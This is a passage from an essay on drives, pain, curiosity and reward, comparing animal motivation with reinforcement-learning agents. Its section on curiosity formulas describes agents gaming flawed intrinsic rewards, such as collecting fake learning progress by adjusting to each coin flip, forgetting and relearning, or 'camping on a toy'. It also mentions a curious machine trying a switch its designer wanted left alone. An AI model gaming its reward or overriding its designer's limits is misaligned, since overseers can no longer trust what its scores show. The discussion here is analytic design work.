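On the traditional view, these patients still have the sensation of pain but have lost the emotion. The philosopher Colin Klein suggests they have lost the sense that the pain is theirs. Gerrans combines the two views. He thinks the brain deals with pain by treating the body as belonging to a single self that it has to look after, and that damage to the back of the insula disrupts this at a basic level, before distress arises. This would explain why the damage in asymbolia is at the back of the insula even though distress seems to depend more on the front.

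Other patients give better evidence that people can feel pain without minding it. Surgeons once treated severe chronic pain with lobotomy, which cuts connections to the front of the brain. Afterwards, patients said the pain was as strong as ever but no longer troubled them, and some people say the same after taking morphine. Lobotomy patients still pulled away from painful stimuli, often more than before, much like the two patients who cried out at pinpricks without reporting anything unpleasant.

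### Why pain is hard to dismiss

The surgeon Paul Brand, who treated people with leprosy, tested a painless warning more directly. As Gwern recounts, his team spent years developing gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and warned patients who couldn't feel either. The patients ignored the warnings, because stopping was inconvenient and carrying on had an immediate benefit. When the team added electric shocks, patients switched the device off before doing something dangerous and switched it on again afterwards.

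This is an anecdote about a few crude devices, and a shock that someone can turn off imitates pain poorly. But that weakness illustrates Gwern's argument that pain has to be hard to dismiss because people plan badly. Someone who could turn pain off whenever it got in the way would do so for what seemed a good reason, such as finishing a race on a broken leg, and would often be wrong. Curiosity alone might lead people to cut themselves to see what happens, and some people do accept shocks out of curiosity.

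Gwern borrows an example of a mind that enjoys whatever its plan requires. If the plan is to run over burning sand to reach water, running feels good to it. If the oasis is dry or much further away than expected, this mind has no signal that anything is wrong, and it may happily run until it collapses. A person's feet would hurt at every step, giving them a constant reason to stop. They can still decide that the water is worth the pain, as people do when they have an injection or, in extreme cases, cut off a trapped hand to save their lives. But if the water doesn't appear, the pain continues and they eventually change their mind.

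So an agent can decide that a plan matters more than pain, but it can't choose to give the pain no weight. Gwern contrasts pain with hunger and thirst, which he thinks people can usually consider and dismiss like a pop-up message on a computer. The contrast seems overdrawn, since severe thirst is very hard to put aside and a mild headache isn't. The difference may depend more on urgency than on the kind of drive.

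Gwern goes too far in also calling painful pain an "outer loss", the kind of feedback that death or bankruptcy gives in his two-level picture. Pain is a signal that evolution built to stand in for damage, and it can be wrong, as when it continues for years after an injury has healed. Pain is harder to reason away than a person's own plans, so it is a useful check on them, but natural selection still has to check pain itself. The soldiers who felt nothing at first also complicate the argument, because the brain can evidently suppress pain when there is something more urgent to do. People cannot suppress it this way at will.

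Nothing in Gwern's argument settles whether the hurting itself is needed, or only a cost that the planner can't remove.

### Could a drop in pleasure do the same job?

In reinforcement learning, punishments are negative rewards, and adding a large enough constant to every reward makes them all positive. Brian Tomasik uses this fact in a 2014 essay on the moral status of artificial agents, which Gwern quotes at length. If the agent lives for a fixed number of steps, the constant raises the total reward for every course of action by the same amount, so the best course stays the same. It would seem odd if the agent stopped suffering only because someone added a constant to its rewards.

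The argument depends on the fixed number of steps. Suppose each step on hot sand is worth −1 and each step in the shade is worth 0. The agent can leave the sand after two steps, for a total of −2, or stay for all ten, for a total of −10. Now add 2 to every reward:

- If the agent always lives for ten steps, leaving earns 2 × 1 + 8 × 2 = 18 and staying earns 10 × 1 = 10.
- If the episode ends when it leaves the sand, leaving earns 2 × 1 = 2 and staying earns 10 × 1 = 10.

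In the fixed lifetime, leaving is still better by 8 points. When leaving ends the episode, the agent should now stay on the sand for as long as it can, because it earns the extra 2 points only while the episode continues. With the original rewards, it would have left as soon as possible. So zero matters when an agent can end the episode, because that is what the agent gets once it is no longer there. An animal can't learn this from its own death, so the problem mainly concerns agents that can foresee an ending or that designers restart after each attempt.

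The constant can also affect learning in a fixed lifetime. The hungry learners in Singh and colleagues' work started with values near zero, so small negative rewards led them to try something new. If all rewards had been positive, the first action that worked even slightly would have looked better than any untried one, unless the starting values had also been raised.

Rewarding an agent for recovery instead of punishing it for injury would be a worse substitute. Lenhart Schubert, a computer scientist whom Tomasik cites, points out that such an agent would have a reason to seek danger so that it could be rewarded for returning to safety. Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward avoids this problem because the reward for returning to the set point is no larger than the penalty for leaving it.

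A drop in pleasure could therefore guide behaviour as well as pain does, if it were as large, as long-lasting and as hard to dismiss. People with asymbolia don't experience such a drop. They seem to have lost the difference between good and bad outcomes, not just the negative value of bad ones.

### Is an itch an order?

An itch is usually less serious than a pain, but it is hard to ignore and comes with an urge to do something specific. The philosopher Richard Hall argued in 2008 that an itch is a kind of command to scratch. Klein extends this view, called imperativism, to pain, hunger and thirst. In The Brains Blog's *Imperativism*, Klein says he knows of no other philosopher who thinks pains are nothing but commands.

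Klein thinks the pain in a sprained ankle is simply an order to protect the ankle. The more it hurts, the more urgent the order, and the place that hurts is the part to protect. On this view, a sharp pain is an order to take a hand off a stove, while the dull ache of a healing burn is an order to treat the hand gently. The two main alternatives are that pain is a report, which represents damage in the ankle much as vision represents a cup on a table, or an evaluation, which represents the damage as bad for the person.

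Klein argues that pain is not a report of damage, mainly because the two match so poorly. A hand on a hot stove can hurt before any damage has occurred, a headache usually involves no injury, and serious wounds can be painless at first. He also doubts that pain reports something vaguer, such as a "disturbance" in the body. A command is useful even if it doesn't identify the problem, but a report that vague is not. For example, a text message saying only that there had been a disturbance at home would be useless, because a burst pipe and a broken window need different responses.

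Kononova accepts that pain and similar states contain commands but denies that they are only commands. Some pains don't seem to contain a command, since nobody can protect a kidney from the stone passing through it. Imperativism also makes it hard to say what is wrong with a pain that outlasts its injury, because a command can't be false the way a report can. The information restriction hypothesis depends on this difference, because it explains some chronic pain as a false belief that the body is still injured.

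Klein also has to explain why people obey the commands he takes pain to be. A command motivates only people who care about whoever gives it, so he suggests that people trust their bodies and care about them. Kononova objects that people often distrust their bodies. They take painkillers, drink coffee when they are tired, and decide that they aren't really hungry. People with chronic pain have particularly good reason to distrust their pain, yet it doesn't seem to motivate them any less. This fits Gwern's view that pain affects decisions whether or not the person agrees with it.

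Asymbolia is also a problem for imperativism. In *The Imperative View of Pain*, Bain uses such cases to argue that pain can't be only a command, and that commands don't explain why pain is unpleasant. Klein can reply that the patients still receive the command but no longer care about the body it concerns. This reply is coherent, but it means that the unpleasantness and the motivation come from caring about the body, not from the pain itself.

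Combining these views seems more promising than relying on any one of them. The computational model already includes a belief that can be true or false, a penalty attached to that belief, and a resulting action. These correspond roughly to a report, an evaluation and a command. Kononova rejects the simplest combination, a single message that both informs and commands, and recommends a theory with several layers.

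Imperativism is useful for comparing drives even if it is incomplete, because commands vary in how specific they are. "Scratch there" comes close to specifying a movement. A person can obey "Protect that ankle" by limping, using a crutch, or asking someone else to do the shopping. Coninx (2020), in *Pain Experiences and Their Link to Action*, questions how closely pain is tied to particular actions at all. "Eat" is even less specific, since the person may have to hunt, cook or earn money first, and has to learn how. The more specific a drive's command is, the less the animal has to learn, and the less the drive helps when the usual action doesn't work.

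Even an itch leaves some choice. People can scratch with a fingernail, a ruler or a door frame, or not scratch at all, and they learn to avoid nettles and rough wool. But scratching relieves most itches at the first attempt, whereas resting a sore ankle doesn't stop the pain, and a hungry person still has to find out where the food is.

Eczema shows the disadvantage of such a specific urge. People with eczema know from long experience that scratching damages their skin, but the urge to scratch doesn't go away. They learn to manage it by cutting their nails, using creams or wearing gloves in bed.

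## Is curiosity a drive, and what happens when it is programmed into a machine?

Nobody has to learn to wonder about a loud noise. Someone who hears a crash in the next room wants to know what it was, and they can get up and look, call out, or ask whoever comes through the door. An itch has an obvious remedy, but curiosity can be satisfied in almost any way that provides the answer.

Curiosity is clearly a drive if a drive doesn't have to involve a bodily need. Researchers disagree about whether it also works like hunger, with a lack that builds up, relief when the lack ends, and a point at which the animal has had enough.

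### A hunger for information?

In work published in 1953, the psychologist Harry Harlow studied monkeys that explored and solved puzzles without a reward. A photograph in a Macmillan psychology textbook shows young monkeys trying to open a complicated lock, with no reward for opening it. This behavior was hard to explain with Hull's theory that animals learn whatever reduces a drive, because opening the lock didn't relieve hunger, thirst or pain. Psychologists could either give up the theory or add a drive to explore to Hull's list of drives.

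Daniel Berlyne, who began experimental research on curiosity in the 1950s, wrote of a "drive to know". As *A Japan-origin motivational framework for diversive and specific curiosity* explains, he thought that novelty, complexity, uncertainty and conflict arouse curiosity. He distinguished diversive exploration, in which a bored animal looks for anything new, from specific exploration, in which an animal tries to settle a particular uncertainty, such as what caused a crash it heard.

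In the version of this idea closest to Hull's, uncertainty is unpleasant and people explore to get rid of it. *Piquing Curiosity* gives the example of someone who finds a strange insect. The insect might be dangerous, so not knowing what it is makes them uncomfortable, and they inspect it until the discomfort goes away.

In *The psychology of curiosity*, Loewenstein (1994) described curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that people get when they notice a gap in their knowledge. People are ignorant of almost everything, but most of it doesn't bother them because they don't notice it. He also wanted to explain why curiosity is so intense, passes so quickly, makes people impulsive, and tends to disappoint them once they satisfy it. For example, someone who can't remember an actor's name may get out of bed to look it up, then lose interest a minute later.

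There is some evidence that curiosity feels bad. *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity* describes a study in which blurred pictures activated brain regions associated with conflict and arousal, and seeing the clear picture activated regions associated with reward. In other studies, people were more curious about a lottery when its outcome was more uncertain, even though they could do nothing with the answer. One paper from that work, *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness*, found that uncertainty also made people less happy.

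Mice also seek out information when it brings them no other reward, according to Columbia's Zuckerman Institute's *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice*, and cells in the front of their brains reflect how much it is worth to them. Medical Xpress' *Brain mechanism of curiosity unraveled* (2021) reports that researchers in the Netherlands found a brain circuit for novelty seeking, which they compared to eating and hunting. A dedicated circuit would be some evidence that curiosity is a separate drive, but it wouldn't show that the drive depends on a lack of anything.

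### Electric shocks for a magician's secret

Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020), in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, compared curiosity with the desire for food by offering people gambles to win either the secret of a magic trick or something to eat. The thirty-two volunteers had not eaten for at least two hours. In each round they watched a short film of a trick or saw a picture of food, such as grapes or a sausage roll, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to know the secret or eat the food. A wheel of fortune then showed their chance of winning, from one in six to five in six, and they decided whether to play.

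A win gave participants a token that might let them see the secret or have the food after the session, while a loss gave them one that might lengthen an electric shock at the end. Each participant had felt the shock beforehand, at a strength that was uncomfortable but not painful, and wore the electrodes throughout. Nobody got a shock at the end, although most of the people the researchers asked had expected one.

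People played less often as the risk of a shock rose, and more often when they had rated the trick or food highly. The same rise in rating multiplied the odds of playing by about 3.2 for tricks and 3.1 for food. Curiosity about a trick's secret therefore influenced their choices about as much as desire for food did, even though they had no use for the secret.

Curiosity doesn't seem to have swayed their decisions by making them more optimistic about their chances. Lau and colleagues asked 29 other people to estimate their chance of winning in each round before they decided. The estimates followed the wheel and didn't depend on the ratings. A statistical comparison favoured no effect of the ratings on the estimates by almost 180 to 1.

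Another 61 people did the task in a brain scanner, about half of them with trivia questions instead of magic tricks. The researchers concentrated on the striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards. One part of it, the nucleus accumbens, was more active when people saw something they would later gamble for than when they saw something they would turn down. At the moment of decision, another part, the caudate nucleus, and areas of the midbrain that contain dopamine neurons were more active before people accepted the gamble than before they declined it. These differences were almost the same for food and for curiosity. Another analysis suggested that a high rating led to activity in the accumbens, then in the caudate, and then to the gamble, but this result was only just statistically significant and rests on correlations.

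The choices are good evidence that information is a reward in Rolls's sense, something people will act and take risks to get, but weaker evidence that curiosity resembles hunger. Two hours is an ordinary gap between meals, so many participants may have wanted a sausage roll without being hungry. The brain findings have a similar problem. The striatum also responds to money and other rewards, so activity there might show only that people had found something worth choosing.

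Lau and colleagues prefer the idea that a trick makes its secret attractive, much as a menu makes every dish attractive to a hungry diner, and that this attraction can outweigh the fear of a shock. They don't think their participants gambled to escape an unpleasant state, but they couldn't rule this out because they didn't ask how being curious felt.

Some people give themselves electric shocks when they have nothing else to do. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* describes an experiment in which people were left alone with their thoughts and a device that gave four types of shock, one of them of uncertain strength. A large majority tried all four, and many said afterwards that they had been curious. Fewer people shocked themselves in a second experiment, in which they could try each strength before the thinking period. Curiosity would explain the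 drop, since they already knew what the shocks felt like, but it doesn't explain why a few people in each experiment pressed the button hundreds of times.

### Where the comparison with hunger fails

Curiosity has no known bodily need behind it, but neither does the itch of a mosquito bite. A more serious difference from hunger is that curiosity has no clear set point. A hungry animal eventually has enough food, but it is hard to say what enough knowledge would be. Loewenstein attributes curiosity to a gap between what people know and what they want to know, and what they want to know can change. Someone who finds out how one card trick works may start to wonder about the others, so learning can make them more curious.

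Treating curiosity as a drive causes a problem in Keramati and Gutkin's formula, in which reward is the fall in a drive. Suppose the drive is the number of questions on a person's mind, and they have none. They open a detective novel, which raises four questions, and the last chapter answers all of them. Their rewards are −4 at the beginning and +4 at the end, which add up to zero. If later rewards count for less, the total is negative, and the formula implies that they should not read the book. It also implies that they should avoid any discovery that raises two questions for each one it settles.

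But an unpleasant gap in knowledge can't by itself explain why people seek out curiosity, as they do when they buy detective novels. Loewenstein himself complained that earlier theories didn't explain this. *The role of intrinsic motivations in attention allocation and shifting* raises the related objection that animals sometimes start exploring when nothing has puzzled them. It describes a rival theory in which each animal has a preferred level of arousal. An animal below that level looks for something new, and an animal above it avoids further stimulation.

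This theory does give curiosity a set point, but for stimulation rather than knowledge. It could explain why a monkey in a dull cage plays with a lock. It doesn't explain why someone who wants to know the murderer's name isn't satisfied by another source of stimulation, such as loud music.

The most convincing answer is probably that two states are involved. *Boredom and curiosity* argues that boredom arises when the surroundings offer little information, and pushes people towards almost anything that offers more. Curiosity arises from a specific gap in knowledge and draws people towards whatever will fill it, even if there is plenty else to look at. On this view, boredom is the state that resembles hunger, since it comes from a lack and many things relieve it. Curiosity about a magic trick is more like a craving for a particular dish. Berlyne drew nearly the same distinction between diversive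 and specific exploration.

### Pleasure in the search

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp proposed that mammals have an emotional system for exploring, which he called SEEKING, and that its activity feels good in itself, even if the animal finds nothing. This would explain why someone chooses to read a detective novel. In the example above, a reward of 1 for each of four evenings spent wondering would be enough to make the novel worth opening.

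Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, offer an evolutionary reason why animals might enjoy exploring for its own sake. They study animals that can learn about an open-ended range of new sights, sounds and actions. Such an animal can't know in advance which experiences will be useful. If it enjoys looking around and moving about, it will learn a great deal, which helps it survive. They cite Aristotle's remark that people love their senses, especially sight, even apart from their usefulness.

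Their evidence that exploring is enjoyable includes the joy animals show when released from confinement. That could also be relief, since being unable to see or move much is presumably unpleasant. The dispute over hunger neurons is similar, and in both cases the answer may depend on whether what the animal wants is within reach. For example, curiosity is miserable when someone is waiting for medical results but pleasant when they are doing a crossword.

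Jablonka and Ginsburg think enjoying the search can also get out of control and lead to addiction, when an animal keeps stimulating itself and learns nothing. In *The seductive lure of curiosity*, FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama review studies in which people asked for useless information even though it made them feel bad.

### Formulas for curiosity

Programmers can make a learning agent curious by giving it a reward computed from its own surprise or learning. This is called intrinsic motivation, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber developed the first formal methods for it around 1990. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026), a research agenda, sets out the main formulas. They apply to agents that have a model of their world, which predicts what they will observe after each action.

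The simplest reward is the model's error:

prediction error reward = distance between the predicted and the actual observation.

An agent with this reward goes where its model is wrong. In a new building, it will go through the doors it hasn't opened, because it can't yet predict what is behind them.

Novelty rewards depend on how often the agent has been somewhere. A simple version is

novelty reward = 1 / number of visits so far,

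which gives 1 for the first visit to a room, 0.5 for the second and 0.1 for the tenth. The agent doesn't need to predict anything, but it does need a way to tell whether it has been in the same situation before.

Learning progress rewards the agent for getting better at predicting:

learning progress = error before learning − error after learning.

The last formula, information gain, measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs. The unit is usually the bit, the amount someone learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely.

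All four rewards will lead to much the same behaviour in a new building, but to different behaviour when the agent finds something it can't learn to predict.

### The noisy television

Suppose a screen in one room shows repeated coin flips. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction is always 0.5. Each flip differs from that prediction by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25, and watching for longer never reduces it. In another room, a lamp comes on every time the agent presses a switch.

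An agent starts with bad predictions, putting the chance of heads at 0.9 and the chance that the switch works at 0.2. It practises with the coin and the switch daily, and by the next day both predictions have moved halfway to the truth. Its average squared errors will be as follows.

| Day | Error, coin | Progress, coin | Error, lamp | Progress, lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | – | 0.64 | – |
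| 2 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.2525 | 0.0075 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Eventually | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error prefers the lamp on the first day. From the second day on, the coin gives it more reward, and if nothing else in the building gives a reward above 0.25 per look, it will watch the screen forever. An agent rewarded for progress prefers the lamp throughout and eventually loses interest in both. This is closer to how people behave, since few of them watch static for long. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) reports that one of Schmidhuber's early models already made agents avoid both the fully predictable and the random.

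But a poor measure of learning progress can keep rewarding an agent that is no longer learning. Belikov's approximate formula compares the error on a single observation before and after the model changes. Suppose the agent predicts a 0.5 chance of heads, sees heads, and moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards what it saw, to 0.55. Its squared error on that flip falls from 0.25 to about 0.20, which looks like progress of 0.05. If the next flip is tails, the prediction moves back down and the agent seems to make progress again. It could collect this reward for ever by adjusting to the last flip, without getting better at predicting the next one. The programmer can avoid this by testing the model on flips it hasn't learned from, or by making its corrections smaller as the evidence builds up.

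An agent that forgets could also cheat by repeatedly forgetting and relearning the same thing. Some skills show no progress for a long time. For example, a monkey may fiddle with a lock all morning and get no better at predicting what it will do until it opens.

With novelty counts, the reward for watching the coin soon fades, because the screen shows only two pictures and the agent sees both many times. But every frame of static earns the full reward, because even a screen of 100 black or white dots can show about 10³⁰ patterns, and the agent will practically never see the same one twice.

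Information gain depends on what the agent's beliefs are about. Suppose the agent thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. If the first flip is tails, the agent gains 1 bit by learning that the coin is fair, and it learns nothing more about the coin from later flips. But if its beliefs are about the present state of the world, which includes how the latest flip landed, it gains another bit with each flip. Belikov makes the same point with a fair die, which gives about 2.6 bits per throw no matter how often the agent throws it.

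One common remedy is to make the agent ignore whatever it can't affect. The programmer trains a second model to work out which action the agent took from what it observed before and after. The coin doesn't help with this, so the model learns to leave it out, and the agent computes its curiosity only from what the model keeps. This works for a coin that flips by itself, but it is less reliable if the agent has a remote control that brings up a new random picture, because the model then has to detect that the picture has changed. The remedy also leaves out things that an animal can't affect but would benefit from learning about, such as the weather.

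A learner sometimes needs to avoid prediction error rather than seek it. The simulated bird did best in the confusing dark room when it was penalized for going where its predictions were poor. In the plain corridors, a reward for neglected actions, which is a form of novelty, helped it. How well a formula for curiosity works therefore depends on what kind of ignorance the learner meets, and evolution may have had to shape curiosity separately in different animals.

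### Having options

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open. Salge and colleagues use this example to introduce empowerment, a reward for being in a position to affect what happens. It differs from curiosity, because the agent doesn't have to learn anything. In words, the formula is

empowerment = uncertainty about what the agent will sense next − uncertainty that remains for someone who knows which action it took,

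with the actions chosen so as to make the difference as large as possible. If every action has a certain result, this comes to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. An agent on an open grid can move in four directions, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves just bump into a wall and leave it where it is, which makes three results and about 1.6 bits. In a cell of a single square its empowerment is zero. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, so an agent with this reward avoids dying without any separate instruction to do so.

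The coin on the screen has no value to this agent. It adds 1 bit of uncertainty to both terms, because knowing the agent's action doesn't help predict the flip.

Empowerment gives an agent a reason to preserve its options, but no reason to explore. Salge and colleagues say that an agent with plenty of options will be satisfied even if it knows little about its surroundings, so they present empowerment as a complement to curiosity.

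Looking only one step ahead also makes an agent miss options. Belikov describes a world in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 twice and then sees a 1 only if the two choices differed. The first choice has no visible effect, and nobody can predict the result from the second without knowing the first. Measured one step at a time, the agent's empowerment is zero, although over two steps it completely controls the result, as with many locks.

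Empowerment has a problem like the noisy television. A dial with 64 settings gives the agent 6 bits at every turn, even after the agent knows the dial perfectly. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and compares it with the hold that computer games have on some people. Two agents can trap each other in the same way. If one sends random messages and the other always gives the same reply to a given message, both can earn the highest possible reward without saying anything useful.

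### Why a curious agent might need to get hungry

Belikov suspects that improving the agent can't remove these traps, because they affect every reward based on information. He points out that people stop playing games, if only because they run out of food or energy, so he suggests giving artificial agents a body that limits them.

In his proposed test world, predators hunt prey and every action uses energy. As a predator's energy falls, its movements become weaker and more erratic, so it has less control over what happens next. It gets no reward for eating, but a predator that seeks control should learn that it has more when well fed, and leave the dial to look for prey. Belikov would measure, among other things, how long the predators spend on toys and how low their energy falls before they set off to hunt. Because a predator might follow prey just because prey is interesting, he would also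 run the world with energy having no effect on movement.

Belikov proposes these experiments but reports no results. The agents might also do poorly, because they would have to learn that chasing prey leads to food, that food leads to steadier movement, and that steadier movement leads to more control. A built-in hunger, meaning a direct reward for eating, would probably help a limited curious agent, just as a built-in penalty for thirst helped learners in the grid with food and water.

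Different forms of curiosity can also correct each other. One method rewards an agent for developing skills that an observer can tell apart by where the agent ends up. An agent that starts in the middle of a round arena can give each skill its own slice of the arena and never go more than a step from the centre. Adding a novelty reward gives it a reason to go further out. But Belikov warns that any fixed combination of such rewards may eventually run out or be exploited. An agent can settle into a cycle of behaviours that still score well, whereas a curious child keeps finding new things to ask. He thinks a world that keeps changing, for example because other agents in it are also learning, might prevent this.

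### When nothing is wrong

An animal whose bodily quantities were all at their set points would have almost nothing to gain under Keramati and Gutkin's reward. It could prepare for a need it had learned to predict, but otherwise it would do best to stay as it was. It would also have no pain to escape. Curiosity would still give it a reason to explore the next valley or try to open a lock.

Learning is also least risky when an animal is well fed. A well-fed monkey can spend an afternoon failing to open a lock and lose only time, which a starving monkey can't spare. Hunger makes animals explore too, but only once they are short of food, and mostly in places where food might be. Curiosity works more like the reward that led simulated learners to open boxes while the boxes were still empty.

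Curiosity's goal is also unusual because it changes as the animal learns. Sweetness and injury are fixed outcomes, and evolution could build in responses to them only because the animal's ancestors had met them. What counts as new or puzzling depends on what the individual animal already knows. An inherited interest in whatever it can't yet predict therefore applies as well to a bicycle or a card trick as to anything its ancestors met.

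The drawback is that curiosity can lead to useless knowledge as easily as useful knowledge. People will risk an electric shock to find out how a magician hid a card, and a machine that tries every switch may try one its designer wanted left alone. An animal's other drives limit the damage, because it eventually gets hungry, tired or hurt and has to stop. An agent whose only drive is curiosity has no other drive to make it stop watching a screen.

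## How do drives differ from the reward that trains an artificial agent?

Mathematically, there may be no difference. Suppose the kitchen robot runs on a battery, and its designer wants it to plug itself in when the battery is low but not when it is full. Plugging in should earn +5 in the first case and 0 in the second. The designer can do this without adding something like hunger, by counting the battery level as part of the robot's state. "At the charger, battery low" and "at the charger, battery full" are then different states, so an ordinary reward function can give them different numbers.

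In Yoshida and colleagues' homeostatic learning setup, the agent's state combines the condition of its body with its situation in the world, and any standard learning method can use the fall in drive as its reward. A grid of 36 squares and a battery with ten levels give 360 combined states, which slows learning but doesn't change the method.

Drives and rewards don't clearly differ in where they come from either. Hunger arises inside the animal, but *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) explains that all of an animal's rewards are internal too, because its reward signals consist of activity in its own neurons. Textbooks usually show reward coming from the environment, but the boundary between agent and environment is partly a matter of convention. A robot's battery gauge, for example, could count as part of the robot or part of its surroundings.

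Curiosity is harder to express as a reward that depends only on the current state, because a reward for novelty depends on what the agent has already seen. The state would have to include the agent's history, or at least everything it has learned. The mathematics still works, but such an agent is almost never in the same state twice, and it can learn little about the next state from the value it stores for this one.

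We also learn little about how an animal's brain works from the fact that a drive can be written as a reward function, because even a fixed response can be described this way. A moth that always flies towards the brightest light, as a fixed response, would perfectly maximise a reward function that gave it 1 point for doing so and 0 otherwise.

Some goals may not fit into a single reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) discusses a proof that the reward hypothesis holds if an agent's preferences meet five conditions. Its preferences don't meet them if it can't compare some of its options, or if it cares about risk in certain ways. An example might be an animal that looks for as much food as possible while keeping its chance of starving below 1%.

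### Who sets the reward?

Engineers choose the rewards for most artificial agents, while evolution produced the rewards of animals. Singh and colleagues' experiments fall between the two, because a program searched for the reward function that scored best on a measure of fitness people had chosen.

Yoshida and colleagues present homeostatic agents as a way to do without a reward system outside the agent's body. The agent can compute the reward signal from its own sensors, but someone still has to choose the set points. An engineer who sets a robot's ideal temperature at 90 degrees instead of 40 changes its goal, just as they would by changing the reward for scorching its gripper.

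Hamidi and Deacon describe evolution as applying a single minimum standard, survival to reproductive age, which an animal can meet only by being good enough at many things at once. Evolution did not reward eyesight and flight separately, whereas an engineer who wants a robot to see well and fly well usually has to reward both.

One proposal is that something like natural selection may happen inside a brain during one lifetime, with patterns of neural activity varying, competing and copying themselves. The patterns that survive might include new reward functions. An animal's goals would then not all be fixed at birth, which would sharpen the contrast with a reward set by an engineer. These mechanisms are hypothetical.

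### Wanting salt for the first time

An experiment with rats and very salty water shows how a reward can depend on the body. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, placed 12 rats in a chamber where metal levers came out of the walls. One lever, accompanied by a sound, always came out before a tube squirted salt solution into the rat's mouth. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and rats normally find it disgusting. A lever on the opposite wall came out before a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever predicted nothing. The rats did not have to do anything to get either solution.

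They soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. When the salt lever appeared, they turned away, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that produce the brain's usual signals of a sodium shortage. The rats had never been short of salt before. The next day, the levers came out again, but no solution followed, so the rats had no chance to discover that salt now tasted good.

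The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared. Within seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. One rat went to the slot in the wall before the lever had come out. The rats treated the sugar lever much as before and continued to ignore the third lever, so the drugs had not just made them more active or more interested in levers.

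Later that day, the rats tasted the salt solution again and mostly reacted with the tongue movements they make to pleasant tastes. A few days later, when their sodium levels had returned to normal, they partly went back to avoiding the lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution since.

The experiment used only twelve rats, and Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that experience with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to treat another lever as attractive. But the change was large and immediate, and it applied only to the lever that predicted salt. Other experiments had similar results. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, rats experiencing their first sodium shortage drank bitter or sour liquids that had once been mixed with salt, even when the salt was left out. In the wild, Kenyan elephants that have chewed salty rocks in a volcanic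 cave reportedly follow the smell of the volcano's smoke back to the mountain.

This is some of the best evidence for a built-in goal. The rats had learned from experience which lever came before salt, but also that salt was horrible. They could not have learned that salt is worth having when the body is short of it, so they must have inherited this.

### Why a stored value isn't enough

The kitchen robot stores one number for each action in each state and corrects that number after each try. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, call this kind of learning model-free, because the learner records how good things have been but has no model of what leads to what. They argue that it can't explain the rats' behaviour.

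Suppose a squirt of salt is worth −10 to a rat. After 50 pairings, the stored value of the salt lever is close to −10. The injection doesn't change this value, because the rat hasn't tasted anything since. A rat that relied on the stored value would avoid the lever until it happened to taste the salt again, and the value would then change gradually.

Counting the body's condition as part of the state doesn't help. "Salt lever, short of salt" becomes a separate state from "salt lever, enough salt", but the rat has never been in it. Its value is still zero, so the rat should ignore the lever. If the rat instead estimates the value from the most similar state it knows, the estimate is −10 again and the rat should run away. Under the formal equivalence, some reward function describes what the rat needs in the new state, but this doesn't explain how the rat could act on that reward before receiving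 it.

One solution is for the rat to predict the outcome instead of just its value. The lever then brings to mind a salty taste, and the rat's current condition determines whether that taste is good or bad. Dayan and Berridge call this model-based because the rat has a simple model in which the lever leads to salt. This account also explains why the sugar lever was unaffected, since that lever brings to mind a different taste.

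The model can be simple. It may be enough for the lever to activate some of the same sensory regions of the brain as the taste does. The rat doesn't have to imagine a sequence of future events, as someone does when planning a trip. The rat also doesn't confuse the lever with the food. In another experiment, hungry rats learned that the arrival of a second rat meant food was coming, and they approached and groomed the other rat rather than trying to eat it.

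Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, found a way to get the same result without a model. Their learner keeps a separate stored value for each type of reward and combines them according to its present needs:

value = weight for salt × salt expected + weight for sugar × sugar expected + …

Suppose the learner expects 10 units of salt from pressing one lever and 10 units of sugar from pressing the other. Its weight for sugar is always +1, while its weight for salt is −1 when it has enough salt and +1 when it has too little.

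| | Salt expected | Sugar expected | Value with enough salt | Value when short of salt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt lever | 10 | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Sugar lever | 0 | 10 | +10 | +10 |
| Third lever | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The injection changes one weight, which changes the value of the salt lever. The stored expectations stay the same, so the learner has nothing to relearn. Stored values can therefore produce the rats' behaviour after all, as long as there are several of them and they record amounts of salt or sugar instead of how good the experience was.

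This method works only if rats are born with a separate value for salt, as Millidge and colleagues assume. That assumption is reasonable because animals need salt to live. But the method can't handle a change that affects one particular food. Dayan and Berridge imagine someone who enjoys the smell of street food, then reads in a newspaper that street food in London is unhygienic. The smell may now put them off in London but still make them hungry in Paris. Their need for food is the same in both cities, so changing the weight for food couldn't produce the difference. A learner needs some kind of model to respond differently in the two cities. Animals may well use separate values for a few vital needs and a model for the rest.

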